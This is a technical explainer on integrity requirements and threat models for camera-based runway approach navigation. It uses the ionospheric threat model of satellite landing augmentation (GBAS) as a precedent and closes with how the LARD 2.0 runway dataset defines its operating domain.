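# Fault Modes and Threat Models for Vision-Based Approach Navigation

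## What a camera-based approach system measures and what an integrity claim promises

Vision-based approach navigation uses an onboard camera's image to work out where an aircraft is relative to the runway ahead. A neural network finds the runway in the image, and software then calculates the camera's position from how the runway appears and its surveyed measurements. Airliners normally get their position on approach by radio, either from the Instrument Landing System (ILS), whose transmitters stand beside the runway, or from satellite navigation (GNSS, which includes GPS) with added corrections. Both come with an integrity claim, a formal promise about how rarely they will give the crew misleading information. A camera system needs the same kind of claim, so its designers must write down what can go wrong, how badly and how often.

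Interference with satellite signals is the main reason for building such systems. *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* (Thys, Macabiau and colleagues) describes how aviation is cutting its older radio beacons back to a minimum network, so precision approaches depend more and more on satellites, while jamming or spoofing near an airport can force a crew to break off the approach. A camera emits nothing and is not disturbed by radio noise. It also needs no ILS transmitters and does not rely directly on GNSS, as *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) notes. *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, from Airbus's research unit Acubed, adds that aircraft can land themselves almost anywhere only if they do not need navigation equipment at every airport. For light aircraft, another reason is the number of landing accidents.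 *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), a joint project of the Swiss company Daedalean and the US Federal Aviation Administration, cites a figure of 41% for the share of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes that happen during landing.

### From image to position

The usual design has three stages. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of runway images, adopts it directly from Daedalean, whose system serves as an example here. Its camera delivers six images a second, each of 3000 × 4096 pixels. In the first stage, a network processes the whole image and outputs a box around each runway in view, with a confidence score. Ordinary tracking software links the boxes from one frame to the next, and the pilot or the flight plan determines which runway is the right one. The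 software then enlarges the chosen box to three times its size, crops the image to it and rescales the crop to 128 × 128 pixels.

The second network receives only this crop and reduces it to a few numbers. In most designs these are the pixel positions of keypoints, which are runway features with known coordinates, typically the four corners. Daedalean chose six other quantities, including the point where the runway's edges would meet and the angles between its lines, because trees or weather can hide a corner and a small error in one corner can greatly shift the calculated altitude. The first stage also varies between designs. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) uses one network to produce boxes, confidences and corners together, and keeps the candidate with the highest confidence if that confidence exceeds 0.25.

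The third stage involves no learning. It solves the perspective-n-point problem, computing the aircraft's pose (three numbers for position and three for orientation) from the pixel positions of the keypoints, their surveyed coordinates on the ground and the camera's optical constants. The solver starts from a guessed pose, calculates where each corner would appear in the image, measures the distance in pixels to where the network put that corner, and adjusts the guess to minimize the sum of the squared distances. If the network also outputs an uncertainty for each corner, the solver gives less weight to the more uncertain corners. Four corners supply eight numbers (a horizontal and a vertical position each) for six unknowns. That leaves only two extra numbers for a residual test, which checks whether the corners fit the known runway shape from any possible pose.

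At long range, an error of one pixel can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres. In an image from a camera like the simulated one in LARD 2.0, with 1024 pixels across a 60° field of view, a runway 45 m wide is about 13 pixels wide at a distance of 3 km. Measuring it one pixel too wide would put the aircraft some 210 m too close, judging by width alone. This is only an indication, because the solver uses more than the width, but measured errors are of the same order. On 1,000 images, Theau and Ducoffe found a median position error of about 70 m when they gave a standard solver the true corners, and 201 m when they gave it the network's. These errors are straight-line distances in three dimensions, mostly from far out, so they cannot be compared directly with the height limits that follow.

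### The terms of the promise, on one approach

A Category I precision approach is the ordinary instrument approach in which the crew must see the runway by a set decision altitude or go around. Its final segment begins about 7 nautical miles from the runway and lasts about 150 seconds.

Accuracy describes how large the position error is in ordinary operation, usually as the value that 95% of errors stay below, but does not limit the other 5%. Integrity is the trust that one can place in the position, including the system's ability to warn users in time when they should not use it. Integrity risk measures this as the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely alert. The alert limit is the largest error that the operation tolerates without an alert. For Category I, the international standard, as CAAP's *Amendment to CAR ANS Part 6* (2023) reproduces it for the Philippines,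 sets this limit at 40 m horizontally and between 35 m and 10 m vertically, and allows a vertical limit above 10 m only after a safety analysis of the specific system.

In flight nobody can compare the error with the alert limit, because nobody knows the error. The system calculates a substitute, the protection level: a bound on the position error that holds with a stated probability even if a listed fault goes undetected. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system must raise an alert and withdraw its position. Zhu, Joerger and Günther (2022), in *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, distinguish two ways in which the substitute can fail. When the true error is larger than the protection level, the information is misleading. When the error is also larger than the alert limit and the system still offers its position for use, the information is hazardously misleading. With a vertical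 alert limit of 10 m and invented values for the rest, the possibilities look like this:

| True height error | Protection level | System output | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 8 m | Position | Normal operation |
| 3 m | 14 m | Alert, no position | Loss of service |
| 9 m | 8 m | Position | Misleading information |
| 25 m | 8 m | Position | Hazardously misleading information |

With a protection level of 8 m, the display looks the same whether the aircraft is 3 m or 25 m from its indicated height. An integrity claim is about how rarely the 25 m case occurs, so watching the display cannot confirm it.

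Continuity is the ability to carry on without interruption once the operation has begun. For Category I, the requirement covers only the last 15 seconds of the approach, and an earlier outage counts against availability. An alert during those 15 seconds is a continuity failure even if it is a false alarm.

A wrong output that the crew or the autopilot accepts is much more dangerous than a lost one. In the risk allocation that Thys and colleagues use, the crew's ability to cope reduces the danger of a lost output by a factor of 2,000 and that of a wrong output by a factor of only seven. When guidance disappears close to the ground, pilots can often continue by eye, but wrong guidance gives them no reason to. The permitted risk is therefore one in ten thousand approaches for lost outputs (continuity) and 3.5 in ten million for wrong ones (integrity). Designers can trade continuity for integrity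 with a stricter residual test, which withholds more good positions but lets through fewer bad ones. A camera system used as a backup can tolerate some extra losses, and Thys and colleagues already assume that weather will make it unusable on one approach in 20. However, this trade helps only if the crew can tell that the output is lost. Balduzzi and colleagues drew separate fault trees for erroneous and lost guidance, both without any indication to the crew. If a display keeps showing the last good position after the output is lost, the guidance soon becomes erroneous.

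### Why the bound depends on a list of faults

Calculating a protection level requires three inputs that the camera cannot measure. The first is a definition of nominal conditions, meaning the operating conditions and error behaviour under which the system counts as fault-free. Similarly, the international standard for satellite navigation, which CAAP (2020) reproduces, assumes a "fault-free receiver" with nominal accuracy and no failures that affect integrity. For a camera system, the nominal error model might be that each corner's pixel error follows a bell curve whose width the network outputs. The second input is a set of fault modes, which are distinct ways in which a measurement departs from that model, such as when the network mistakes the edge of a taxiway for the edge of the runway. The third is the threat model, which is the whole set of fault modes with their causes, parameters,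 bounds and assumed probabilities. Airport stations for satellite-guided approaches have long used such a model for disturbances in the ionosphere.

How the three enter the bound is easiest to see in a formula. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, took over the method from satellite receivers and applied it to runway keypoints. For each axis of the pose their protection level has the form

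PL = g × λ + k × σ

The term k × σ covers ordinary noise. σ is the standard deviation of the position error under nominal conditions, which follows from the pixel uncertainty and the viewing geometry, and k is the number of standard deviations needed to meet the risk budget. If the designers allow noise alone to exceed the bound once in ten million approaches, k is about 5.3. With an alert limit of 10 m, σ can then be no more than 1.9 m, before any allowance for faults, so a system that is accurate by everyday standards can still be unusable for the approach.

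The term g × λ covers a fault that the residual test misses. A fault usually leaves some misfit between the corners and the runway shape, and λ is the largest misfit that the test can miss with the tolerated probability. The factor g converts misfit into position error. It is large for a fault that moves the estimated position far but barely distorts the shape, and the calculation uses the largest g of any fault on the list.

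The protection level depends on all three. The nominal model fixes σ and the unit in which the test measures misfit. Bruvik and colleagues show that with equal noise on all keypoints, both terms grow in proportion to that noise, so a network that reports half its true noise halves the protection level even though the danger is unchanged. The list of fault modes determines which values of g are considered. The probabilities in the threat model determine λ. If faults occur more often, the test may miss fewer of them, so the bound must be larger.

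If any fault is allowed, the error bound is infinite. Suppose that all four corners shift in the image exactly as they would if the aircraft were 30 m higher. The solver finds a perfect fit 30 m too high, and the residual is no larger than usual. The same could happen with an error of 300 m. Bruvik and colleagues therefore restrict faults to a set of fault hypotheses, each of which assumes that one particular set of keypoints is faulty. With four corners and all six pose values unknown, their method can monitor a fault in only one corner at a time. Faults in two or more corners count toward the unmonitored risk, the part of the integrity risk assigned to faults that the monitor does not check, and the designers must subtract it from the budget. The sum over hypotheses bounds the total risk only if the hypotheses and the unmonitored faults together cover everything that can happen. The probabilities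 of the hypotheses are currently assumptions. Satellite faults have a monitoring history, but Bruvik and colleagues found no comparable record for keypoint networks and assumed that each corner fails independently with the same probability.

### Failure without a broken component

The traditional way to draw up a fault list is to go through the equipment and ask how each part can fail. For a camera system, this gives a list of dirty or distorted lenses, calibration errors, power interruptions, processor crashes, and bits flipped by radiation. Manufacturers handle these faults with established methods such as failure-rate statistics and duplicate units. Thys and colleagues leave them to equipment certification, on the core assumption that a measurement would be correct if no sensor or processing failure had occurred. They place errors that originate in the scene in a separate branch, for the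 navigation system to monitor.

A learned detector does not fit neatly on either side of this division. Its designers never wrote a rule for what a runway corner looks like. They adjusted the network until it did well on example images, and on an image outside the range of those examples, according to Balduzzi and colleagues, the model could behave in any way. Its own uncertainty estimate is not reliable protection either. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, warn that a network can report high confidence on such images and be severely wrong. It can put the corner in the wrong place even though the lens is clean, the processor has executed every instruction correctly and the weights are exactly those the designers approved. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning that the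 component works as built but its design is not adequate to the situation. They distinguish it from a component failure, in which a part no longer works as built.

Spare parts help against breakage but do little against insufficiency. Three identical cameras feeding three copies of one network will tend to agree on the wrong corner. Daedalean ran four networks in parallel, with the same architecture but different random starting values, and treated disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Balduzzi and colleagues add that such an arrangement requires a justification for assuming that the networks do not share failure modes.

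The insufficiency can also lie outside the network. On a test flight at Vero Beach in Florida, Daedalean's system slightly underestimated both its distance from the runway and its height above it because the runway width in its database was slightly wrong. A single camera image gives the shape of the view but not its scale, so this system takes the scale from the recorded width. If that width is 5% too small, the distance and height estimates are also 5% too small, while the angle of descent, which depends on their ratio, remains correct. At 3 km on a 3° approach, the height error is about 8 m, most of a 10 m alert limit. No part had broken, and Balduzzi and colleagues included this cause in the fault tree for erroneous guidance.

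## How GBAS turned ionospheric storms into a bounded threat model

The ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere, delays satellite signals by an amount that varies with the time of day, the season and the activity of the Sun. These delays can cause position errors in a satellite-guided aircraft even when every satellite, receiver and computer works as built, which makes them a useful precedent for the faults of a camera system. The engineers behind the Ground Based Augmentation System (GBAS), the airport station that sends corrections for satellite-guided approaches, could not control the ionosphere or reliably forecast its worst behaviour. They therefore decided how bad it could get, expressed this as ranges for a few parameters, and designed the station to be safe anywhere within those ranges.

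### Why the correction fails

A GBAS station usually has four satellite receivers with antennas at surveyed points on the airport. The station uses these known positions to calculate the error in each measured distance to a satellite (the range), then broadcasts that error as a correction. The aircraft applies the correction to its own range to the same satellite. This removes the errors shared by the station and the aircraft, including nearly all of the ionospheric delay on an ordinary day.

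However, the two signals cross the ionosphere some kilometres apart. Engineers treat the ionosphere as a thin shell 350 km up and call each crossing a pierce point. If the delay is 5 m at both pierce points, the correction removes all of it. If it is 5 m for the station and 8 m for the aircraft, a 3 m error remains in the aircraft's range measurement. The size of the delay therefore matters much less than its gradient, the change in delay per kilometre.

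The receiver's own noise filter makes this worse. A receiver measures range by timing a code, which is noisy, and also tracks the phase of the carrier wave, which is precise but only shows changes in range. The filter averages the code over a time constant of 100 seconds and uses the carrier to account for the aircraft's movement in the meantime. Unfortunately, the ionosphere delays the code and advances the carrier by the same amount. When the delay changes, the two measurements drift apart at twice the rate of the change, and the filter carries the discrepancy forward. For an aircraft flying steadily towards the station through a constant gradient, ICAO's *GBAS safety assessment guidance related to anomalous ionospheric conditions* (2023), from the UN body that sets aviation standards, gives the approximation

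range error ≈ gradient × (x + 2τv)

where x is the distance between aircraft and station, τ is the time constant and v is the aircraft's speed. At 70 m/s and 100 seconds, 2τv comes to 14 km. An aircraft 6 km from the station at its decision height is therefore as exposed as if it were 20 km away with no filter. The steepest gradient that analysts have verified in the United States is 412 mm/km, and 0.412 m/km × 20 km is about 8.2 m. Jung and Lee (2012), in *Long-term ionospheric anomaly monitoring for ground based augmentation systems*, give the same calculation with the same result.

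This is the error in a single range measurement. Its effect on the aircraft's estimated height depends on where the satellites are in the sky. For the worst satellite positions and timing, Jung and Lee estimate a vertical error of a few tens of metres, well above the strictest alert limit of 10 m.

### Ordinary days and the storms of 2003

Pullen, Lee and colleagues report in *A Validated Solution for the Threat of Ionosphere Spatial Anomalies* that on an ordinary day the gradient has a standard deviation of only 2 to 4 mm/km for a satellite directly overhead. Over the same 20 km, a gradient of 4 mm/km produces an error of 8 cm. The nominal error model easily covers an error of this size. The station broadcasts a standard deviation for the gradient, σ_vig, and the aircraft includes it in its protection level.

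ICAO calls a gradient anomalous when it exceeds six times σ_vig, after adjusting for the longer path that signals from low satellites take through the ionosphere. If σ_vig is 4 mm/km, the threshold for a satellite directly overhead is 24 mm/km. This is close to the 25 mm/km limit below which Jung and Lee judged that gradients do not threaten GBAS users.

Until 2002, nobody had identified larger gradients as a danger to GBAS. That year, researchers examining data from the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), which provides satellite-navigation corrections across the United States, found that gradients had reached many times their nominal size during a storm in April 2000. They were still studying that storm when more severe ones followed in late October and November 2003, after a major eruption on the Sun. Pullen and colleagues list ten storm days between 2000 and 2004 that analysts examined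 in detail. Only four had gradients severe enough to endanger a Category I approach: 29, 30 and 31 October and 20 November 2003.

In the last and worst of these storms, seven neighbouring receivers in northern Ohio and southern Michigan recorded a sharp-edged region of very high delay that moved roughly west-south-west at about 200 m/s. The 412 mm/km gradient comes from this storm and is about a hundred times the upper nominal value.

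### From receiver archives to a moving wedge

The raw data came mostly from the Continuously Operating Reference Stations, a US network of permanent satellite receivers with public archives. Analysts took pairs of stations tracking the same satellite and divided the difference in ionospheric delay by the distance between the stations. Each pair represented an airport station and an approaching aircraft.

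Many of the steepest gradients that such a search finds are not in the ionosphere at all. A receiver that briefly loses a signal can produce one, and so can a small uncorrected bias between its two frequencies. The original analysis relied on automatic screening followed by manual checks by experts and graduate students at Stanford University. Jung and Lee later automated more of the work, and their figures show how much the analysts have to throw away. For 20 November 2003 they compared 278 stations that had a neighbour within 100 km and found 57 apparent gradients above 300 mm/km. The software then applied three tests:

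- It rejected two candidates because the estimated delay was negative, which is physically impossible.
- It rejected 24 because the gradient was large but almost constant. In a real storm it varies erratically, whereas a receiver bias stays put.
- It rejected six after a check against a separate estimate from one frequency only, which is less prone to signal loss.

Manual inspection confirmed 16 of the remaining 25 candidates. On 9 November 2004, an active day without dangerous gradients, the same search found 33 candidates, and the software correctly rejected all of them.

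The screening can also discard real events. The third test rejects a candidate if the single-frequency data are missing at that moment, because nobody can validate it without them. But a disturbed ionosphere can itself make receivers lose signals, so there may have been gradients larger than the largest validated one that receivers did not record cleanly.

The next step was to represent the surviving events with a simple wedge model, in which the delay is constant on either side of a front and rises linearly across it. The front is straight and infinitely long, and it moves at a constant speed. The model describes it by its slope g, width w, speed v and total difference in delay D, which equals g × w. Real fronts bend back and forth, as Pullen and colleagues acknowledge, but a wedge has few enough parameters for a simulation to go through every combination.

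For Category I approaches in the conterminous United States (the 48 adjoining states), Jung and Lee list these bounds:

| Parameter | Bound |
|---|---|
| Slope, satellite less than 15° above the horizon | Up to 375 mm/km |
| Slope, satellite between 15° and 65° | Rises evenly from 375 to 425 mm/km |
| Slope, satellite above 65° | Up to 425 mm/km |
| Width | 25 to 200 km |
| Speed over the ground | 0 to 750 m/s |
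| Total difference in delay | Up to 50 m |

The last row also restricts how the other values can be combined. At 425 mm/km the delay reaches 50 m after 118 km, so a front with that slope and a width of 150 km lies outside the model even though each value is within its own range. The slope is by far the most important parameter, and the exact width makes little difference to the error because every observed front seems to have been at least 25 km wide.

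These slope bounds are only 3 to 4% above the largest validated gradients, which were 412 mm/km for a high satellite and 360 mm/km for a low one. The margins of 13 and 15 mm/km are meant to cover measurement and estimation errors and include no allowance for a storm worse than that of November 2003.

The margin looks thin even for measurement error. When Jung and Lee reprocessed the 412 mm/km event with their faster method, they obtained 387 mm/km, mainly because they estimated the receiver biases differently. The difference of 25 mm/km is almost twice the margin, although the newer value is the lower one. Both figures are also averages over the 51 km between the two receivers, so they would not reveal a short, steeper stretch of the front. Such a stretch matters because an aircraft at decision height is no more than 5 to 10 km from its GBAS station. Jung and Lee name receiver spacing as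 a limitation of the model.

### Searching for the worst case

How much harm a front can do depends partly on whether the station detects it. The station monitors how fast the code and carrier drift apart. According to Pullen and colleagues, this monitor is almost certain to exclude a satellite within 100 seconds once the drift reaches 0.04 m/s. But it reacts only to change over time. The station's pierce point moves as the satellite crosses the sky, and if the front moves with it at the same speed, the station measures a constant delay and detects nothing, while the aircraft flies through the gradient and builds up the full error. With a slope of 412 mm/km, the front has to move at about 49 m/s relative to the pierce point before the drift reaches 0.04 m/s.

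For this reason the designers run a simulation. For each satellite it goes through the slopes and speeds that the model allows, takes the worst width, and finds the largest range error that the monitor could miss. The next step converts range errors into height errors. Each satellite has a factor S, the number of metres of height error that one metre of range error causes, which depends on the arrangement of all the satellites in use. The simulation assumes that a front affects two satellites at once and tries every possible pair. When both errors push the height the same way, the result for a pair is

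height error = |S₁ε₁ + S₂ε₂| + K × σ

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the two range errors and K × σ allows for ordinary noise on top. Where the two errors would partly cancel, the simulation sets the second to zero, so a second affected satellite can never improve the result. With invented factors of 1.5 for both satellites and range errors of 8.2 m, the first term alone is 24.6 m.

An error of that size would be far above the alert limit of 10 m, yet the analysis can accept it because designers compare the result with a separate limit, which applies only to ionospheric anomalies and is not available to the aircraft. At a decision height of 200 feet this limit is 28.78 m, the value used in *Real-Time Ionospheric Threat Adaptation to Increase CAT-I GBAS Availability in Equatorial Regions* (Caamano, Juan and colleagues, 2026). Pullen and colleagues supported a separate limit because the rest of the calculation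 was already very pessimistic and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was increasingly confident that approaches to 200 feet would be safe with alert limits of up to 35 m. They added that this method had not been fully validated. The claim that GBAS is safe in the worst storm therefore depends as much on this larger limit, which allows errors that would ordinarily count as hazardously misleading, as on the bounds of the wedge.

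If an arrangement of satellites fails the comparison, the station has to stop aircraft from using it, which is called geometry screening. An aircraft may temporarily be without one or two satellites, for instance while manoeuvring, and the station cannot tell which ones, so it checks every set the aircraft might be using. The station cannot forbid a set directly, because the receiver on board only compares its own protection level with the ordinary alert limit. It instead broadcasts a σ_vig larger than the true one. It raises the value in small steps until the protection level of every unsafe set exceeds the alert limit, which makes the aircraft reject those sets.

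The inflated value also raises the protection levels of the safe sets, making some of them unusable too. In a simulation for Memphis, Tennessee, Pullen and colleagues found that σ_vig had to rise to 2.45 times its normal value at the worst moment of the day. The US programme preferred a simpler station that uses a fixed factor calculated in advance. For Memphis, Pullen and colleagues projected that this factor would have to be about 3.2 to stay valid for three years. Additional satellites generally make the factor larger because they create more sets that the station has to check.

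### Treating the threat as always present

This calculation gives no credit for the rarity of such storms. Mayer, Belabbas and colleagues (2009), in *Ionosphere Threat Space Model Assessment for GBAS*, report that the Category I community agreed that the station should always assume the worst front in the threat model is present. They estimate that such fronts had occurred only a few times in ten years. But a Category I station cannot detect all of them, and the assumption protects against the ones it misses.

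Assigning a probability to the dangerous gradient would make the monitors' task much easier. In the budget that Caamano, Juan and colleagues adopt, the probability that such a gradient exists, multiplied by the probability of missing it, may not exceed one in a hundred million per approach. If the gradient is always present, the monitors may miss it only once in a hundred million times, but if it is present on one approach in a thousand, they may miss it once in a hundred thousand times.

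The best reason for refusing this credit is that nobody knows how probable the severe events are. Jung and Lee point out that the model is based on only a few of them and that their probability is hard to determine. The four dangerous days in the US record all fell within little more than three weeks, which is a poor basis for a yearly rate. General magnetic activity is not a dependable guide either. The Kp index, a common measure of it on a scale from 0 to 9, reached 8.7 on both 20 November 2003 and 9 November 2004, but no gradient exceeded 25 mm/km on the second date. It is also unclear what an average would mean, because during a storm every aircraft approaching an airport beneath it faces the same danger for as long as the front is there, however quiet the preceding years were. According to ICAO, the integrity requirement is meant to protect the user on any approach.

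In other respects the method is pessimistic, because it assumes that the worst slope coincides with the worst speed and direction, two badly placed satellites and an aircraft at the worst point of its approach. *A Validated Solution for the Threat of Ionosphere Spatial Anomalies* calls it extremely conservative to combine the two-satellite case with a probability of one. The method still relies partly on probability, because the noise term K × σ assumes that the worst anomaly occurs on one approach in 100,000. Pullen and colleagues suggested dropping this term in regions where the bounds on the wedge are wider.

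Category I GBAS also makes this assumption because the ground station alone must protect against the ionosphere. For landings in lower visibility, a newer type of GBAS adds monitors on board the aircraft. Caamano, Gerbeth and colleagues note in *Using a Wide Area Receiver Network to Support GBAS Ionospheric Monitoring* that this type relies on its monitors to detect a worst-case gradient instead of assuming that one is always present.

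The claim still depends on how steep storm gradients are, although assuming that a storm is always present removes any dependence on how often storms occur. If a front of 500 mm/km passed over a station designed for 425 mm/km, the range errors could be larger than any in the simulation, and the station would not withdraw the affected satellites unless its monitor happened to detect the front.

### Why each region has its own bounds

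The steepest gradient in the German threat model is a third of the American one, and the steepest in the Brazilian model is twice the American one. The table shows each bound and the range error it would cause over the effective 20 km of the earlier example.

| Region | Main cause of steep gradients | Steepest slope in the model | Range error over 20 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Magnetic storms | 140 mm/km | 2.8 m |
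| Conterminous United States | Magnetic storms | 425 mm/km | 8.5 m |
| Asia-Pacific, low latitudes | Plasma bubbles | 600 mm/km | 12.0 m |
| Brazil | Plasma bubbles | 860 mm/km | 17.2 m |

For the German model, Mayer and colleagues screened all publicly available two-frequency data for the region from 1998 to 2008, a full solar cycle. They found 16 periods of relevant activity, examined each by hand, and then used the denser German survey network to estimate the slope, speed and width of the fronts.

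Near the magnetic equator, a different mechanism produces plasma bubbles after sunset. These are regions of unusually low plasma density with steep edges. They are frequent in years of high solar activity and, in the Asia-Pacific region, most common around the equinoxes, whereas a storm like that of November 2003 is exceptional.

ICAO's *Regional Ionospheric Threat Model for GBAS* (2016) pooled data from six places in Asia. The largest gradients ranged from 145 mm/km in Bangkok to 518 mm/km on the Japanese island of Ishigaki. The working group set the bound at 600 mm/km for satellites at any elevation, although gradients tended to be larger for low satellites, and left the other wedge parameters undefined. This bound is 16% above the largest observed gradient, compared with 3% in the United States and about 1% in Brazil, where Caamano, Gerbeth and colleagues cite gradients of up to 850.7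 mm/km. There is evidently no common rule for how far a bound should lie above the largest recorded gradient.

Applying one region's threat model to another is risky, even with an added margin. For regions with little data, Pullen and colleagues proposed using the US bounds of the time with the maximum gradient raised from 330 to 400 mm/km. They expected this to provide a great deal of margin. The gradients later found in Brazil were more than twice as steep, and even the US maximum turned out to be 412 mm/km.

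### What the fixed bounds cost, and an attempt to replace them

A wide bound is safe but makes the system unavailable much of the time. A study cited by Caamano, Gerbeth and colleagues found that, with the Brazilian model, a Category I station in Rio de Janeiro would be available 99.3% of the time by day but only 58.3% at night, against a requirement of 99%. Because the station assumes the worst gradient every night, it loses service even on quiet nights. At times σ_vig reaches 25.5 mm/km, the largest value the station can broadcast, and the station also has to inflate σ_vig for its own measurement errors. In 2019, Yoon and colleagues tried assigning a probability to extreme bubbles, which raised nighttime availability in Rio to 89.6%, still below the requirement.

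Caamano, Juan and colleagues still assume that a threat is present but let its size vary. A network of receivers outside the airport monitors the ionosphere in real time and gives the station a separate maximum gradient for each satellite. If the network detects nothing, the station uses the largest gradient that could have escaped detection. If the network detects a gradient and can estimate it reliably, the station uses the estimate plus a margin for its uncertainty. If the network detects something but cannot estimate it reliably, the station goes back to the regional worst case. The rest of the geometry screening stays the same.

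They tested this with 2014 data from eight receivers in the state of São Paulo and a simulated station at Guaratinguetá airport. In the cautious version, the airport station might still track a satellite that the network had lost. The optimistic version assumes that both would lose it, and also that every receiver detects gradients as well as the best one. Availability at night was as follows:

| Night | Fixed bound of 860 mm/km | Network, cautious | Network, optimistic |
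|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 79.5% | 94.6% | 97.95% |
| Active | 59.77% | 79.83% | 84.13% |

None of these values reaches 99%. In the cautious version, the network could miss gradients as steep as 860 mm/km on satellites below 35° elevation, so it often brought no benefit for those satellites. Many of the missed bubbles moved at 40 m/s, the lowest speed in the model, and changed the measured delay too slowly to be detected. In other cases the satellite had only just risen and the outer receivers could not yet pick up its signal. On the active night, bubbles affected almost all visible satellites for about an hour and a half before midnight, and the station had to return to the fixed bound.

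The method's integrity case also needs more work. To meet the budget of one miss in a hundred million, Caamano, Juan and colleagues allow the nearest receiver to miss a gradient one time in a hundred and each of the other six one time in ten, then multiply the seven probabilities. Multiplying them is valid only if the misses are independent and all seven receivers had a chance to detect the gradient. In the simulations, however, a bubble counted as detected as soon as the signal at one receiver was strong enough. The 860,706 simulated cases were also not exhaustive, and the team says anyone using the method in practice should repeat the simulations. The availability figures are therefore better evidence of how much real-time estimates could help than of whether they are safe to use.

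### How the US bounds changed

The US model of about 2006, which Pullen and colleagues describe, set considerably lower limits on ionospheric slope than the one that followed. For satellites above 12° elevation, the maximum was 330 mm/km, and it applied only to fronts faster than 354 m/s. For satellites below 12° the maximum was 150 mm/km, and for any front slower than 90 m/s it was 125 mm/km. The later model raised the limits to 425 mm/km for high satellites and 375 mm/km for low ones, regardless of front speed. This increases the range error for a low satellite in the 20 km example from 3.0 to 7.5 m.

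The larger gradients came from further analysis of 20 November 2003, a day that the earlier version had already covered. *Observations of low-elevation ionospheric anomalies for ground-based augmentation of GNSS* reports that most of the very steep gradients appeared on high-elevation satellites, but several extreme ones appeared on satellites below 15°. A threat model built from old recordings, including one for cameras, may likewise miss extreme cases that are already in the archives.

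The FAA used the later version in approving Honeywell's SLS-4000, a GBAS station for US airports. Jung and Lee nevertheless consider it unacceptable to rely on the model indefinitely without further investigation, and they designed their automated search to run for as long as GBAS depends on such bounds. Every day it checks two indices of magnetic activity. If both indicate a severe storm, it downloads the receiver data, calculates the gradients between all suitable pairs of stations and sends those that pass the screening to an analyst. If a confirmed gradient exceeds the bounds, the people responsible for the model consider changing it. In the trial on the November 2003 data, the search found 13 real gradients that earlier analysts had missed because they had not compared every pair. All 13 were within the existing bounds.

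ICAO recommends updating the model at least once a year and accepts that later observations may also show that the original bounds were too cautious. It notes that dense receiver networks have existed only since the solar maximum around 2000, so the record covers little more than two solar cycles, whose peaks differ in strength. In the tropics, the daily check of magnetic indices is not sufficient because plasma bubbles do not depend on magnetic storms. ICAO advises selecting data there by local time and concentrating on the hours after sunset.

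## Defining nominal conditions for a learned runway detector

A definition of nominal conditions specifies the domain in which crews may use the system and models the system's errors inside that domain. In GBAS, the threshold for anomalous gradients marks the edge of the domain, and σ_vig describes the errors inside it. For a camera system, engineers specify the domain as an operational design domain (ODD), which lists the permitted ranges of position, attitude, runway type, light and weather. They usually model the pixel error of each keypoint with a Gaussian distribution.

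The domain and the error model depend on each other. An error model measured in clear daylight does not apply to fog, and designers cannot include fog in the domain until they have an error model for it. Few data connect the two. *PASS* (2026), which describes a simulator for developing integrity algorithms, notes that existing datasets lack the weather and light labels and the independent error references needed to show where a visual error model remains trustworthy.

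### The declared domain of LARD 2.0

LARD 2.0, the public set of runway images, has an explicit domain that can serve as an example. Bougacha and colleagues restrict it to the part of the approach between 6,000 m and 280 m before the runway threshold. They measure the lateral path angle from the threshold and the vertical path angle from a point on the centreline 305 m beyond it. The limits on yaw and roll tighten as the aircraft gets closer:

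| Variable | 6,000 to 4,500 m | 4,500 to 2,500 m | 2,500 to 280 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral path angle | ±3° | ±3° | ±3° |
| Vertical path angle | 1.8° to 5.2° | 1.8° to 5.2° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Pitch | −15° to +5° | −15° to +5° | −15° to +5° |
| Yaw from runway heading | ±24° | ±24° | ±18.5° |
| Roll | ±30° | ±15° | ±10° |

At 6,000 m, these angles allow the aircraft to be up to 314 m either side of the centreline and between about 200 and 570 m above the runway. At 280 m, they allow only 15 m either side and heights of 18 to 53 m.

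Close to the runway, the domain is therefore narrower than the errors the operation allows. The horizontal alert limit for Category I is 40 m, and an aircraft 40 m off the centreline leaves the domain about 760 m before the threshold. On a 3° path, it reaches the 200-foot decision height about 860 m before the threshold, when it is still just inside the domain. A system that guided the aircraft further down would need a smaller alert limit or an error model for positions outside this domain.

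The domain also requires good weather and "piano" markings, the row of stripes at the start of a runway. Weather is limited because some of the image sources behind LARD 2.0 cannot show night or bad weather, and Bougacha and colleagues wanted to compare all of them under the same conditions. A manufacturer would instead have to first define the visibility, precipitation, terrain and runways that the landing system will encounter, then derive the dataset from that definition, as *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) proposes.

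These choices exclude night, fog, rain and runways without piano markings. They also exclude the last 280 m and more than half of the final approach segment, which begins about 13 km out. The choice of airports restricts the domain further, which the table does not show. Bougacha and colleagues started with the 300 busiest airports in the world and kept the 260 with usable satellite images, so the small airfields that matter to light aircraft are mostly missing.

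Earlier domains were also narrower in the runway layouts they allowed. The first version of the dataset, *LARD* (2023), covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which builds on that version, requires the whole runway to be visible and the aircraft to be in the approach cone of only one runway. These conditions make the detector's task easier, but someone then has to ensure that the aircraft never uses the system at an airport with close parallel runways.

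LARD 2.0 surrounds the domain with a band called the Extended ODD. A pose belongs to it if at least one variable is outside its normal range but none exceeds twice its limit. The band exists partly because the same coordinates fall in slightly different places in different image sources, and because yaw, pitch and roll affect one another. A pose near the edge can therefore be inside the domain in one source and outside it in another. The rule as written is incomplete. It is clear for a range such as ±3°, but doubling the lower vertical limit of 1.8° gives 3.6°, which is well inside the normal range.

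The scoring method of LARD 2.0 does not penalize a detector for either missing or finding a runway in this band. This is reasonable for comparing detectors, but an integrity analysis has to count every situation, including those in this band, as either nominal or part of the threat model.

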